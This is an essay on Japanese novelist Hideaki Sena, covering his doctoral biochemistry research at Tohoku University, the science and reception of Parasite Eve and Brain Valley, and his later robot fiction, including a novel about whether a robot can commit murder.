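# Hideaki Sena: from pharmaceutical research at Tohoku University to novels about robots and AI

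## Doctoral research at Tohoku University and early writing

Hideaki Sena (born 1968) is a Japanese novelist who trained as a pharmaceutical scientist at Tohoku University in Sendai. He was still a graduate student when *Parasite Eve*, his first published novel, won the Japan Horror Novel Prize in 1995. Since then he has written fiction and popular science about the brain, robots and artificial intelligence, and he later returned to Tohoku as a professor.

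When Lisa Lynch asked Sena, in *Mitochodrial Combustion at Club Parasite*, how he had come to the idea of *Parasite Eve*, he answered that his research at the time was on fatty acid metabolism in the mitochondria of rat liver. This is closer to biochemistry than to pharmacology, since pharmacologists mostly study what drugs do to the body, while researchers in Sena's area study which enzymes break down fat molecules and where in the cell they do it. English-language accounts tend to describe him less exactly, as a pharmacologist. For example, the author note that the German bookseller Hugendubel prints with the novel gives him a doctorate in pharmacology.

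### How cells take fatty acids apart

A mitochondrion is a structure inside a cell that releases energy from food and carries a small amount of its own DNA. Fat is one of its main fuels. A fatty acid is a chain of carbon atoms, often sixteen or eighteen, with an acid group at one end. Before the chain can yield energy, the cell attaches it to a carrier molecule, coenzyme A, forming an acyl-CoA. Beta-oxidation then shortens the chain from the acid end, two carbons at a time.

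The review article *Peroxisomal Alterations in Prostate Cancer* lists four steps in each round of beta-oxidation. First, an enzyme removes hydrogen from the second and third carbons, counting from the acid end, leaving a double bond between them. Another enzyme adds water across that bond, which puts an oxygen on the third carbon. Removing more hydrogen then turns the oxygen-bearing group into a ketone. Finally, an enzyme cuts the chain between the second and third carbons, releasing a two-carbon piece, acetyl-CoA. The rest of the chain picks up a new coenzyme A and goes back to the first step. The process is named after the third carbon, which chemists call the beta carbon. A sixteen-carbon chain goes through seven rounds and ends up as eight molecules of acetyl-CoA.

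These steps work well for a saturated fatty acid, whose chain starts with no double bonds. The double bonds in an unsaturated chain are the wrong kind and in the wrong places. The first step makes a double bond at carbon 2 with the *trans* shape, meaning that the chain continues on opposite sides of it. Natural double bonds are nearly all *cis*, with both ends of the chain on the same side and a kink between them. As the chain gets shorter, these bonds get closer to the acid end, until one of them interferes with the process.

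Breaking down linoleic acid, which is common in vegetable oils, requires both of the enzymes that Sena appears to have studied for his thesis. The acid has eighteen carbons and *cis* double bonds at carbons 9 and 12. Three ordinary rounds remove six carbons, which leaves the first double bond at carbon 3. The first step of the next round cannot form a double bond between carbons 2 and 3, because carbon 3 already has one. Enoyl-CoA isomerase shifts the existing bond from carbon 3 to carbon 2 and makes it *trans*. This is the bond the first step would have produced, so the round can continue.

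By the end of that round the second double bond has reached carbon 4. The first step can run this time, but it leaves the chain with two neighbouring double bonds, a *trans* one at carbon 2 and a *cis* one at carbon 4. This stalls the normal sequence. The other enzyme, 2,4-dienoyl-CoA reductase, then adds hydrogen from a carrier called NADPH, which turns the two double bonds into one at carbon 3. The isomerase moves this bond to carbon 2, as *The Physiological and Pathological Role of Acyl-CoA Oxidation* describes, and the remaining chain breaks down normally. Each molecule of linoleic acid therefore needs the isomerase twice and the reductase once.

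Biochemists had settled on this route only recently when Sena was a student. Kimura (1987), in *Purification and Characterization of 2,4-Dienoyl-CoA Reductases*, a Tohoku pharmacy thesis, starts from an older account, in which a double bond at an even-numbered position survives in the *cis* form until it reaches carbon 2. Water then adds to it in the wrong orientation, producing the mirror image of the normal intermediate, which an extra enzyme (an epimerase) has to invert before the third step. Three years later, Hirose (1990) wrote in *cDNA Cloning and Subcellular Distribution of Rat Liver 2,4-Dienoyl-CoA Reductase* that recent work had shown the reductase to be essential for such bonds. Consistent with this, Schiaffi, Pavoncello and colleagues (2025), in *The essential role of 2,4-dienoyl-CoA reductase*, found that beta-oxidation as a whole becomes congested in the gut bacterium *E. coli*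 without the enzyme.

### Where in the cell the two enzymes sit

Liver cells break down fat in peroxisomes as well as in mitochondria. Peroxisomes are smaller compartments that take in very long and branched fatty acids, among others. The breakdown there follows the same four steps, with a different enzyme for the first, and unsaturated chains meet the same obstacles. This raises the questions of whether peroxisomes also have a reductase and an isomerase and, if so, whether these are the same proteins as the mitochondrial ones. Hirose called the second question unresolved for the reductase.

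In *不飽和脂肪酸代謝酵素2,4-ジエノイル-CoAレダクターゼ及びΔ³,Δ²-エノイル-CoAイソメラーゼの細胞内局在性に関する基礎的研究* (roughly, "Basic research on the subcellular localisation of the unsaturated fatty acid metabolising enzymes 2,4-dienoyl-CoA reductase and Δ³,Δ²-enoyl-CoA isomerase"), Suzuki (1996) studied where the two enzymes are located within cells. Tohoku University granted the doctorate in pharmaceutical sciences on 26 March 1996. After a five-page introduction, the thesis covers antibody staining of rat tissue, beginning with light microscopy.

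Antibody staining, or immunohistochemistry, shows where an enzyme is in a tissue. The researcher purifies the enzyme, injects it into an animal, usually a rabbit, and collects the antibodies the animal makes against it. On a thin slice of tissue, these antibodies stick to the enzyme, and a second reagent makes them visible with either a coloured deposit or tiny grains of gold. Under a light microscope, the colour shows which cells contain the enzyme, but mitochondria and peroxisomes both look like small granules at that magnification. Telling them apart with confidence requires the gold grains and an electron microscope.

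Tohoku researchers had already tried both versions on the reductase. For two weeks they fed rats either ordinary food or the same food with 2 per cent of a plasticiser that makes liver cells grow more peroxisomes. Under the light microscope, the enzyme appeared in granules in the liver cells proper, in the lining of the small bile ducts and in the cells along the liver's blood channels. The plasticiser barely changed this pattern. According to Hirose, the electron microscope showed the enzyme in both compartments, but mostly in the mitochondria.

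Other laboratories interpreted the evidence differently. In *The known purified mammalian 2,4-dienoyl-CoA reductases are mitochondrial isoenzymes*, Harmainen, Sormunen and colleagues raised rabbit antibodies against the reductase, purified them on a column and tested them on mitochondria and peroxisomes from rat liver. They detected the enzyme only in the mitochondria. *Studies on the Metabolism of Unsaturated Fatty Acids. XV*, however, reports the purification of a reductase from rat liver peroxisomes, with subunits of molecular weight 33,000 in a complex of close to 120,000. This implies that peroxisomes contain the enzyme, unless fragments of mitochondria contaminated the sample, which is the usual concern with such work.

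Hirose's antibody bound the peroxisomal enzyme as well as the mitochondrial one, and it removed all the reductase activity from a peroxisome extract. Yet he found only one gene for the enzyme. The protein it encodes starts out with an extra stretch at its front end, of the kind that directs many proteins into mitochondria, whereas biochemists thought that peroxisomal proteins carried their signal at the back. Hirose suggested that one gene might supply both compartments, but he did not explain how some of the protein would get to the peroxisome.

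Tomioka, Aihara and colleagues (1991), in *Detection of Heat-Stable Δ3, Δ2-Enoyl-CoA Isomerase*, found isomerase activity in both kinds of sample, and their antibody detected a single protein with a molecular weight of about 30,000 in each. They also gave some rats clofibrate, a lipid-lowering drug that makes rat livers grow more peroxisomes, but it raised the amount of isomerase mainly in the mitochondria.

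The same team published a paper on the reductase in the year of the thesis, with a Hideaki Suzuki as third of six authors. In *Subcellular Distribution of Rat Liver NADPH-2, 4-Dienoyl-CoA Reductase*, Mizugaki, Hirose and colleagues (1996) compared the livers of normal rats with those of rats treated with clofibrate. They separated the contents of the liver cells by spinning them in a sucrose solution that grows denser towards the bottom of the tube. Mitochondria and peroxisomes settle at different depths, so the researchers could draw them off separately and measure the enzyme in each fraction. In both groups, most of the activity was in the mitochondrial fraction.

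The antibody tests were less conclusive. The team's ordinary antibody, a mixture of many antibodies against the purified enzyme, detected the reductase in the mitochondrial fraction. They then selected two sets of antibodies from this mixture, one that bound purified mitochondrial reductase and one that bound a piece of protein made from a cloned copy of the mitochondrial gene. Both sets should have favoured the mitochondrial enzyme, but they also bound the peroxisomal one. Mizugaki and colleagues concluded that antibodies could not distinguish the two. This fairly directly contradicts Harmainen and colleagues, who had also purified their antibodies but detected no reductase in peroxisomes. It does not prove that the two enzymes are the same protein, because antibodies bind small patches of a protein's surface, and related proteins can share those patches.

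It is hard to tell how much of this was Suzuki's own work. Hirose's 1990 thesis already contains the sucrose separation, the clofibrate treatment and the antibodies selected with cloned protein, with much the same results. The paper looks largely like a late publication of those experiments. Suzuki, the younger student, is more likely to have done the staining of tissue for both enzymes.

Biochemists now accept that peroxisomes have both enzymes, as *Metabolic Interplay between Peroxisomes and Other Subcellular Organelles* records. The isomerase has two forms, one found only in mitochondria and the other in both mitochondria and peroxisomes. The peroxisomal reductase, called DECR2 in *Peroxisomal Metabolite and Cofactor Transport in Humans*, comes from a separate gene. Hirose's idea of a single gene for both compartments was therefore wrong, but the Tohoku group was right that peroxisomes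 have a reductase.

### Hideaki Suzuki and Hideaki Sena

The thesis and the paper both bear the name Suzuki, and neither the library's catalogue entry nor the paper's abstract mentions Sena, so attributing them to him is an inference, though a good one. Sena is a pen name, and biographical accounts give his real surname as Suzuki. The given name on the thesis is Hideaki, written with the same two characters the novelist uses. The university and field also match. Sena's comments to Lynch about fatty acids and rat liver mitochondria closely match the subject of the thesis, and a degree in March 1996 is consistent with his still being a student when his novel appeared in 1995. The only reason for doubt is that Suzuki is one of the most common surnames in Japan and Hideaki is an ordinary given name, but it is unlikely that a second Hideaki Suzuki at Tohoku worked on the same narrow subject in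 the same years.

*Hideaki Sena*, a web profile from Academic Influence, wrongly lists his doctorate as a "PhD Pharmacology" from Kyoto University. Japan's National Diet Library lists Tohoku as the university that awarded the doctorate for the Suzuki thesis. Even if that thesis is not Sena's, the Kyoto entry is doubtful, because the same profile describes him as a graduate student at Tohoku when he wrote *Parasite Eve*.

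### Writing before and alongside the laboratory

Sena told Lynch that he had written stories since elementary school. He first wanted to draw comics and later to become a mystery writer, and he began writing science fiction at 14 or 15. During his doctoral years he wrote his first novel and "Gene", a novella about the genome project, which came out in 1996, the year he received his degree.

Sena's favourite science fiction as a boy included the novels of Sakyo Komatsu and Taku Mayumura and the comics of Osamu Tezuka. Komatsu (born 1931) had studied Italian literature at Kyoto University. In *An Interview with Komatsu Sakyô*, Napier, Tatsumi and colleagues (2002) count him among the "Three Greats" of the first generation of postwar Japanese science fiction. Sena mentions two of Komatsu's books to Lynch, the huge bestseller *Japan Sinks* (1973) and *The Day of Resurrection* (1964), a disaster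 novel about a virus. He cites the second as an early Japanese example of fiction about biotechnology, but doesn't link it to his own horror novel about mitochondria. He says only that Komatsu's stories were favourites of his when he discusses the writer's influence.

Sena says he especially loved the comics of Fujiko F. Fujio, who created the robot cat Doraemon and was one of the two artists who shared the pen name Fujiko Fujio. He says he learned about writing science fiction from these comics, and that Fujiko had read a lot of older science fiction and borrowed many ideas from it. So Sena probably got some of the genre's ideas second-hand, in stories short enough for a children's comic.

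Sena says he learned how to write by studying the American writers Dean Koontz, Richard Matheson, William Goldman and Richard Preston, most of them outside science fiction. Koontz, a prolific author of suspense and horror, seems to have influenced him most. Sena describes himself as a big collector of Koontz's books, and in 1998 he and a translator friend published *Complete Dean Koontz*, a large critical study. The influence he acknowledges most plainly is Koontz's manual *How to Write Best-Selling Fiction* (1981).

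## Parasite Eve, the first novel

Toshiaki Nagashima, the hero of *Parasite Eve*, studies mitochondria in a university laboratory, a field close to Sena's own. The story starts when his wife, Kiyomi, crashes her car and is left brain-dead. Surgeons transplant one of her kidneys into a fourteen-year-old girl, Mariko Anzai. Toshiaki wants to keep some part of Kiyomi alive, so he gets hold of her liver and grows cells from it in his laboratory. He labels the culture Eve 1.

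Kiyomi's mitochondria turn out to have arranged all this. In the novel they are intelligent and have waited through most of evolutionary history for the right host. They caused the crash and, according to the plot summary in The Complete Review's *Parasite Eve*, also compel Toshiaki to culture the cells. Eve 1 grows into a creature that can take Kiyomi's shape, control people through their own mitochondria and make them burst into flames. It takes over Toshiaki's assistant and announces itself through her at a scientific conference. Then it rapes Toshiaki for his sperm, fertilises an egg and implants it in Mariko, whose new kidney has prepared her body to accept it. The child is supposed to found a species that will replace humans. It is born almost at once, but mitochondria from Toshiaki's sperm fight the maternal ones for control of its body, and Toshiaki dies merging himself with it.

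### Endosymbiosis and Mitochondrial Eve

Lynch traces this plot to two scientific ideas. One is endosymbiotic theory, which holds that mitochondria descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. The theory is standard biology, though Lynch says only that this "might" have happened. The DNA in mitochondria usually forms a ring, like a bacterium's, and mitochondria multiply by dividing in two. Their protein-building machinery also resembles that of bacteria more than that of the rest of the cell. The partnership is well over a billion years old.

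The other idea is Mitochondrial Eve, the woman from whom all living people inherit their mitochondrial DNA through the female line. Her existence follows from simple counting. Everyone has one mother, but sisters share theirs, so the number of separate female lines can only stay the same or shrink going back in time, until one remains. She had a mother of her own, and other women were alive at the same time. They may also have living descendants, but only through at least one son, and sons do not pass on their mitochondria.

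To work out where and when she lived, Cann, Stoneking and Wilson (1987), in *Mitochondrial DNA and Human Evolution*, compared mitochondrial DNA from 147 people, using 145 placentas and two cell lines. Lynch gives the sample as 136 women, which matches neither this figure nor the 133 distinct types of DNA they found. They cut each sample with twelve enzymes, each of which cuts DNA only at a particular short sequence. A cut that appears in one person's DNA but not in another's reveals a mutation. The enzymes let them check about 9 per cent of the mitochondrial genome, at 467 sites, of which 195 varied between people.

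They then looked for the family tree that needed the fewest mutations to explain the differences. It had two main branches, one with only African types and the other with types from all five populations in the study. Putting the ancestor in Africa required the fewest migrations between continents. To date the ancestor, they estimated from the settlement of New Guinea, Australia and the Americas that mitochondrial DNA diverges by 2 to 4 per cent every million years. The types at the deepest split in the tree differed by about 0.57 per cent on average. Dividing that by the two rates puts the ancestor roughly 140,000 to 290,000 years ago.

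The study had obvious weak points, such as a sample in which eighteen of the twenty "Africans" were Black Americans. Interviewed in *All About Mitochondrial Eve* (Gitschier, 2010), Cann recalled critics objecting to this and conceded that there had been "some leaps of faith". Lynch's claim that later evidence undermined Eve's legitimacy as a historical reality is too strong. The dispute was over the place and the date, and the main result has held up. *African mitochondrial haplogroup L7* (Maier, Runfeldt and colleagues, 2022) still traces human mitochondrial DNA to one African woman, about 145,000 years ago.

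Both ideas were current in Japan when Sena was writing. He told Lynch about a television programme on mitochondrial symbiosis and a bestselling popular science book about Mitochondrial Eve and the selfish gene. Many scientists thought the book unreliable, and they at first grouped Sena with its author when *Parasite Eve* appeared. He says they gradually realised that he approached science writing differently.

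Lynch reads the novel's mitochondria as those of the African Eve herself, handed down to everyone alive and waiting inside us like a dormant army. But Sena says his monster comes from the liver cells of Kiyomi, a modern woman, and is "just borrowing an image" of Mitochondrial Eve, which he calls a little trick of description. The distinction matters for the science because the 1987 study does not imply that the ancestral mitochondria survive unchanged. Cann and colleagues found that two people's mitochondrial DNA differed on average at about one position in 300.

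### Where the biology stops

Endosymbiotic theory itself shows why a revolt of the mitochondria is impossible. Over their long history inside other cells, mitochondria lost most of their genes or passed them to the cell nucleus. The human mitochondrial genome is only 16,569 base pairs long and encodes thirteen of the more than one thousand proteins a mitochondrion needs. The nucleus carries the genes for the rest, including the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA, so mitochondria could not reproduce without their host.

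Much of the rest exaggerates real biology, though the mind control has no biological basis. A transplanted kidney keeps the donor's mitochondria, so Sena had some basis for treating Mariko's new organ as a piece of Kiyomi. Researchers keep human liver cells alive in dishes, although normal adult ones barely multiply there. Mitochondria release heat, but the blood brings them fuel and oxygen far too slowly for them to set anyone on fire.

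The ending is odder because it relies on separate male and female lines of mitochondria, which humans don't have. Sperm contain mitochondria, which help power their swimming, but the egg normally destroys them after fertilisation, and a man gets his own mitochondria from his mother. According to *Evidence for multi-copy Mega-NUMTs in the human genome*, researchers have discredited most reports of human fathers passing on mitochondrial DNA, and very deep sequencing found no sign of it. One well-known case remains, a patient whose diseased muscle contained mostly mitochondrial DNA that matched his father's. Some animals, including mussels, do have separate male and female lines, so Sena's idea is closer to their biology than to human biology.

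Lynch asked Sena how much of the science was speculative. He said he was not sure he had a proper reply, and pointed her to *Life with Mitochondria*, his popular science book from December 2000, which discusses recent mitochondrial research in relation to the novel. He mentioned two findings from the book. The first was that mitochondria act as a switch for the death of their host, presumably a reference to apoptosis, in which a damaged or unneeded cell dismantles itself after its mitochondria leak certain proteins. The second was that mitochondrial RNA "sets the development of the host". He may have had fruit flies in mind, where mitochondrial RNA helps to form the cells that later become eggs and sperm. Both findings give mitochondria more influence over the cell than their usual description as a power plant suggests, though neither implies that they have a will.

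### The Japan Horror Novel Prize

LibraryThing's *Japan Horror Novel Award* records that the publisher Kadokawa and the broadcaster Fuji TV founded the prize in 1994 and that the 1995 round was the second. These dates do not fit the usual description of Sena in English-language sources as the first winner. Hugendubel's author note calls him the first recipient, and Publishers Weekly's *Parasite Eve*, a review of the English translation, says the novel won "the first Japan Horror Novel Award".

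The most likely explanation is that the judges awarded no grand prize in 1994, only lesser honours. *Parasite Eve* would then be the first novel to win the grand prize, but in the second round, so it would be fair to call it the "first winner" but not the winner of "the first award". The LibraryThing record lists neither Sena nor the result of the first round, so it doesn't confirm this or rule it out.

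The same author note credits Sena and Koji Suzuki, whose novel *Spiral* came out the same summer, with starting a smart new style of Japanese horror. Publishers write such notes to sell books, but Sena explained his success in a similar way. He told Lynch that people were amazed to find science in a horror novel, and that Japan had plenty of doctors who wrote fiction but very few novelists who did basic molecular biology.

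### Readers, scientists and reviewers

The novel reached the top of the Japanese bestseller list, which surprised Sena. Most of his readers were not scientists, and he says they enjoyed the vivid descriptions of experiments, transplant surgery and life in a biochemistry laboratory, which few Japanese novels had covered. Many biochemists also welcomed the book because they felt it accurately conveyed the atmosphere of their workplaces. Others were repelled by its fictional ideas and thought that a scientist should not tell a "lie", even in a novel. This account is Sena's own, and he doesn't name the critics, so their number and exact objections are hard to know.

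He doesn't answer the charge directly, but later in the interview he says that his novels are entertainment and that he sometimes overstates facts or picks an unusual case for the reader's sake. This is a reasonable defence of the scenes in which people burst into flames, but a weaker one of the smaller inventions, which appear among accurate laboratory procedures and which a reader without training can't recognise.

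American readers had to wait ten years for a translation. Sena had told Lynch that very few people could translate Japanese mystery, horror or science fiction, as opposed to classics and literary novels. The New York publisher Vertical published Tyran Grillo's English translation in 2005. The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought that the book had lost something in translation and that Sena never made his outlandish premise believable, despite the academic notes. The reviewer found parts of the plot close to farce and warned that fans of Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a thriller about nanotechnology, would be disappointed.

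The Complete Review gave the novel a B and was kinder about the details, finding the medical and laboratory scenes authentic. Its reviewer also noted the endnotes, which explain everything from Eppendorf tubes (small plastic sample tubes) to RT-PCR, a method for detecting RNA. But the reviewer saw a ghost story about possession and exorcism beneath the science, and compared the novel to *Prey* as another book with sound details and a silly plot. Kowabana's *Book Review* (2018) is warmer and says readers will finish the novel understanding kidney transplants and mitochondria very well. The reviews suggest that Sena's training made the laboratory scenes credible, but not the monster.

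The English translation is partly to blame. Reviewing the 2008 paperback for *Time*, Andrew Monahan complained of a "slew of mistranslations" that the publisher had not corrected, though he found some of the botched phrases accidentally beautiful. An e-book followed in 2016, but Kodansha's *Parasite Eve* page now lists it as unavailable.

### Biotechnology and bioethics

Lynch sees Toshiaki as a twenty-first-century Frankenstein whose pride and love of genetic engineering blind him to his limits. Sena does not accept that the book is a warning. "I'm not insisting on the danger of biotechnology in Parasite Eve," he told her. The plot supports him, since the mitochondria push Toshiaki into growing the cells. If they control him, his experiment can hardly be a lesson about scientists who choose to go too far.

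Sena was interested in how attached researchers get to their material. He told Lynch that scientists sometimes fall in love with their cultured cells or laboratory animals, and often call cancer cells "cute". Some had told him that they could understand wanting to culture the cells of one's own wife. He says he tried to describe this feeling, which seems to lie behind Toshiaki's strangest behaviour, keeping his dead wife's liver cells in an incubator. Some of Sena's colleagues apparently sympathised with Toshiaki, though most readers would find what he does horrifying.

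Sena also thinks that scientists should consider bioethics and that most scientists in Japan had little chance to do so. He sometimes spoke about these issues at symposiums as a writer. This is consistent with his remark about danger, because he can want scientists to reflect on their work without seeing it as a threat.

Sena told Lynch that the Japanese medical system was one of the novel's themes, but did not say which part of it he meant. He was probably thinking of transplants. Japan did not legalise the removal of organs from brain-dead donors until 1997, two years after the novel came out, and many people doubted that such donors were really dead. Mariko has the same doubt about the woman whose kidney she received. The Complete Review's reviewer found her worry irritating, but people in Japan were still debating the question in 1995.

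### The film and the game

Kadokawa and Fuji TV, the two founders of the prize, also produced the film. Masayuki Ochiai directed it, and it opened in Japan on 1 February 1997. It cost 550 million yen and earned about 490 million in Japan. Sena says the first half is very similar to his story but the second half departs from it, and he supposes a completely faithful version would have cost too much. Ochiai later complained that the producers had forced him to make a love story, which was another reason for the changes. In the film, Toshiaki embraces the creature on the hospital roof and they burn together before Mariko can bear the child.

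Square released its video game *Parasite Eve* for the PlayStation in March 1998. It sold over 1.5 million copies within a few years, by Lynch's figure, and is the main reason many people outside Japan know the title. The game continues the novel's story in New York, with a police officer named Aya Brea as its heroine. Square made the arrangement with Sena's publisher, and the game's designers wrote the story. Sena did not know the plot until the game went on sale. The French national library's catalogue entry, BnF's *Sukuwea*, describes the game as inspired by characters Sena created, but he told Lynch that none of its characters were his. He considers a manga version the most faithful to the novel.

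## Brain Valley, later prizes and the turn to robots

Sena's second novel, *Brain Valley* (1997), moves from a university laboratory to Braintech, a huge facility where promising scholars from many fields study the brain. Takaoka, a neuroscientist there, encounters a series of strange phenomena. The plot is about what they mean and the project's real purpose.

Sena told Lynch that the novel covers brain science, research on sign language in chimpanzees, and artificial life. It also draws on scientific studies of alien abduction and of near-death and out-of-body experiences. He said he had tried to write scientifically about occult phenomena.

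### Occult experiences as brain science

People sincerely report being abducted by aliens, and a researcher can study these experiences without involving aliens by asking what was happening in the brain at the time. During dreaming sleep the brain paralyses most of the body's muscles. Sometimes a person wakes before the paralysis lifts, unable to move, often with a feeling of weight on the chest and a strong sense that someone else is in the room. The Japanese call this *kanashibari* and traditionally blamed ghosts. Some Americans with the same experience concluded that aliens had visited them. Sleep paralysis doesn't explain every report, since many of the detailed abduction stories emerged years later under hypnosis.

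Near-death experiences are harder to study. Some people whose hearts have stopped later describe a tunnel, a bright light and a feeling of great calm. The anaesthetic ketamine can produce similar experiences, which suggests that the brain can generate them by itself. But doctors can rarely tell whether the patient had the experience while the heart was stopped or during recovery.

In an out-of-body experience, people seem to see themselves from outside, usually from above. The brain normally locates the body by combining sight, touch and balance, and the illusion probably arises when these signals don't match. Swiss neurologists found good evidence for this five years after *Brain Valley*, when they repeatedly triggered such experiences by electrically stimulating one spot on a patient's brain.

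The chimpanzees and the artificial life raise a different question, whether anything other than a human being can have a mind like ours. From the 1960s, American psychologists taught chimpanzees to use dozens of signs from American Sign Language. This may not have been language, however. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the projects, concluded from his own videotapes that his chimpanzee was mostly copying its teachers and had no grammar. Artificial life starts from computer programs instead of animals. In the best-known experiments of the early 1990s, short programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory with occasional errors, and the versions that copied themselves most efficiently took over. Parasitic programs soon appeared that used other programs' copying instructions. Nobody had designed them, so some researchers hoped that more complicated behaviour, perhaps even intelligence,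 might evolve in the same way.

Sena told Lynch that *Brain Valley* is mostly practical scientific speculation, but that its most important idea is fictional and nobody could write a scientific paper with it. He said *Parasite Eve* relies more on popular imagination. A companion volume of essays on the science of *Brain Valley* followed in 1998. Its title, roughly "Science Closing In on 'God'", reveals much about what Braintech is looking for.

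### The Nihon SF Taisho Award

*Brain Valley* won the Nihon SF Taisho Award for 1998. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, the country's association of professionals in the field, has given the award every year since 1980. Sena described it to Lynch as the Japanese Nebula, after the award that American science fiction writers give. Professionals in the field give both awards, but the Japanese one is open to films, animation and comics as well as prose. Katsuhiro Otomo's comic *Domu* won it in 1983.

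Established science fiction writers gave this award to a published book, whereas Sena had won the Japan Horror Novel Prize with an unpublished manuscript. Hugendubel's author note also lists the "Japan Sci-Fi Award" for *Brain Valley*, evidently the same prize.

### What the reader cards showed

Japanese publishers often include a postcard in a new book for readers to send back with their opinions. The cards in *Brain Valley* had questions about how difficult and how enjoyable the book was, and Sena analysed the replies himself. About 56 per cent of respondents found the novel difficult or very difficult, while 84 per cent found it enjoyable or very enjoyable. He concluded that his readers enjoyed the difficulty of the scientific terms and descriptions.

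The figures support part of this. Difficult science didn't ruin the novel for most of the people who sent in a card. The two percentages add up to 140, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 40 per cent found the book both difficult and enjoyable, which is at least seven in ten of those who found it difficult.

Whether they enjoyed the difficulty itself is less clear, because Sena gave Lynch only the totals for readers who enjoyed the book and readers who found it hard. If everyone who disliked the book also found it hard, then about 71 per cent of the readers who struggled enjoyed it, compared with all of the others. If everyone who disliked it found it easy, then all the readers who struggled enjoyed it, compared with about 64 per cent of the others. Sena could have settled the matter by comparing enjoyment in the two groups.

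The sample is a bigger problem because it includes only readers who returned a card, and people who gave up halfway through a long novel about neuroscience probably seldom did. Sena doesn't say how many cards came back. Among all buyers, the share who enjoyed the book was probably lower than 84 per cent, and the share who found it difficult may well have been higher than 56 per cent.

### A science fiction award for a writer outside the genre

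Sena told Lynch that even with the award he did not feel like a science fiction writer, because his first novel had won a prize for horror. He belonged to the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan but also went to meetings of the Mystery Writers of Japan and the Japan Writers' Association. He saw his enjoyment of thinking about science, and the scientific concepts he always described, as what his books had in common. The traces of science fiction in them came from his childhood reading.

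He wasn't very strict about this. In the same answer he said that one could call *Parasite Eve* science fiction, and that many Japanese readers classed it as horror and *Brain Valley* as science fiction. He seems to have been talking more about where he belonged as a writer than about how to classify the books. In 2011 he became president of the science fiction writers' association.

Sena said that publishers avoided calling their authors science fiction writers because the genre had no wide market in Japan, and that most Japanese novelists who dealt with biotechnology passed for mystery or mainstream writers. One exception he admired was Tatsuaki Ishiguro, a doctor at the University of Tokyo who wrote stories in the form of medical papers, with tables, photographs and DNA sequences. Sena's own novels put the science in thriller plots, which are much easier to sell.

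### From teaching to full-time writing

After his doctorate, Sena taught in the nursing school of Miyagi University, which opened near Sendai in 1997. He seems to have left to write full-time in about 2000. His output fits that date. His third novel, *The August Museum*, came out in October 2000 and *Life with Mitochondria* in December, and he was already working on another book when he answered Lynch's questions.

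The author note at Hugendubel describes Sena in the present tense as lecturing on microbiology and genre fiction. The description may date from his Miyagi post, since nursing students normally take microbiology. It could also refer to occasional lectures he gave as a full-time novelist. The note is undated and doesn't mention a university, so it is weak evidence that he still had a teaching job when the English *Parasite Eve* appeared in 2005.

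### The plans of 2000

Sena called *The August Museum* a sort of modern fantasy about virtual reality, Egyptian archaeology and the study of museums. It has little to do with biology or robots. When Lynch asked about his next projects, Sena said he was writing a nonfiction book about robotics and planned some novellas on the same subject. He also had in mind a novel about the influenza virus and a nonfiction book about museums.

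Within four years of the interview, Sena had gone from novelist of the life sciences to one of Japan's most prolific writers on robots. Bungeishunju published his nonfiction book *Robot 21st Century* in 2001 and his fiction book *Tomorrow's Robots* in 2002. He then brought out *Robot Opera* (2004), a large anthology of robot fiction and robot culture.

He didn't tell Lynch why he had chosen robots as a subject, but it was a natural choice in Japan at the time. Sony had put its robot dog Aibo on sale in 1999, and in November 2000 Honda introduced ASIMO, a walking robot about the height of a child. Sena had also come close to the subject in *Brain Valley*, where he asked whether chimpanzees and self-copying programs could have minds.

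### Tomorrow's Robots

*Tomorrow's Robots* is a set of linked stories, much as Sena had planned. Most are set in a near future where robots are becoming part of ordinary life, and their characters are often researchers or owners who have grown attached to a machine. Bungeishunju reissued the book in 2005 under the title of one of the stories, "Hal".

These stories deal with the difficulty of telling how much of a robot's apparent mind its owner has projected onto it. People read feelings into anything that moves towards them and responds when they speak, and Aibo's owners were already doing so with a machine that had very simple internal workings. An owner may be unable to tell a robot that is fond of them from one that only behaves that way, and what the robot feels, if anything, remains an open question. Fiction can follow the owner's attachment over years, which laboratory tests seldom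 do, and show how it affects the person.

Another story, "Child of Atom", draws on Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, known in Japan as Atom, whom many Japanese roboticists credit with their choice of career. In the comic, Atom comes to life on 7 April 2003, a date Japanese readers had known for half a century. Sena's collection appeared only months before that date, when real robots were still far less capable than Atom, who has a sense of justice and can make friends. ASIMO could walk, but only for a short time before its battery ran down.

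### Descartes' Locked Room

The novel that followed, *デカルトの密室*, centres on a much harder question. The short summary in the National Diet Library's record begins with whether an artificial intelligence can commit "murder" of its own will, then turns to where the boundary between humans and machines lies and where the mind is. Shinchosha published the 471-page book in August 2005, with the English title *Descartes' Locked Room* on the cover.

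The main characters are Yusuke Ogata, a robotics researcher, and Kenichi, the humanoid robot he built. Ogata travels to an artificial intelligence contest, where he meets Francine Ohara, a brilliant scientist. Someone then locks him in a room, and Kenichi kills Ohara.

In this murder mystery, the reader learns early on that the robot Kenichi killed someone, but not whether it was murder. Murder requires intent. If another person manipulated Kenichi into the act, that person is the murderer and Kenichi is the weapon, as a gun would be. If a fault in the program caused the killing, there may be no murderer at all. Kenichi is a murderer only if he understood what he was doing and chose to do it, in which case he must have something like a mind. An investigation into his motive therefore has to establish whether he can have motives.

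Kenichi can only be judged from outside. An investigator could in principle read every instruction his program carried out and still not know whether those steps amounted to a decision. The same is true of a human brain, though we normally say without hesitation that people decide things. Sena also has Kenichi narrate part of the story. Readers tend to assume that anyone who says "I" in a novel has an inner life, so they attribute a mind to the robot before considering whether he has one.

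René Descartes, the French philosopher named in the title, held that the mind is a different substance from the body and that animals are machines without minds. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he proposed two ways to tell a machine from a person, however human it looked. A machine might utter words, but it could never arrange them to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. It might also do some things better than people do, but it would fail at others, because it would need a separate mechanism for every situation, whereas human reason works in all of them.

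Contests for artificial intelligence have often used a version of the first test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. But his conclusion was nearly the opposite of Descartes's. He expected machines to pass, and he thought we should then judge whether they think by much the same standard we use for other people. A killing raises harder questions than a conversation does. A court would have to credit Kenichi with intentions to hold him responsible, or else find a reason to excuse him that didn't also excuse human beings, whose brains are physical systems too.

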